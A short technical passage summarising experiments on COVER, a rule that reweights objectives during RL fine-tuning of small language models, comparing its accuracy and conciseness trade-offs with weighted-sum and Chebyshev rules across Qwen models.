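COVER starts with a weighted sum and raises an objective's weight when the link between that objective and the training updates becomes too weak. In the mathematics task, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, while the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so part of the gain may come from weighting accuracy more heavily. Training on accuracy alone reached an accuracy of 0.535.

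In a single run on the same model, the smooth Chebyshev rule reached an accuracy of 0.44, slightly above COVER's 0.42 in the matching comparison, but its responses were three to four times as long. Whether that trade-off is an improvement depends on how much the user minds long answers.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rule. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 were on two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum showed interference, losing 0.20 from its peak accuracy while COVER lost 0.04. But when Lu and Jiang trained that model with GRPO, the weighted sum showed no interference, and both methods finished with an accuracy of 0.62.
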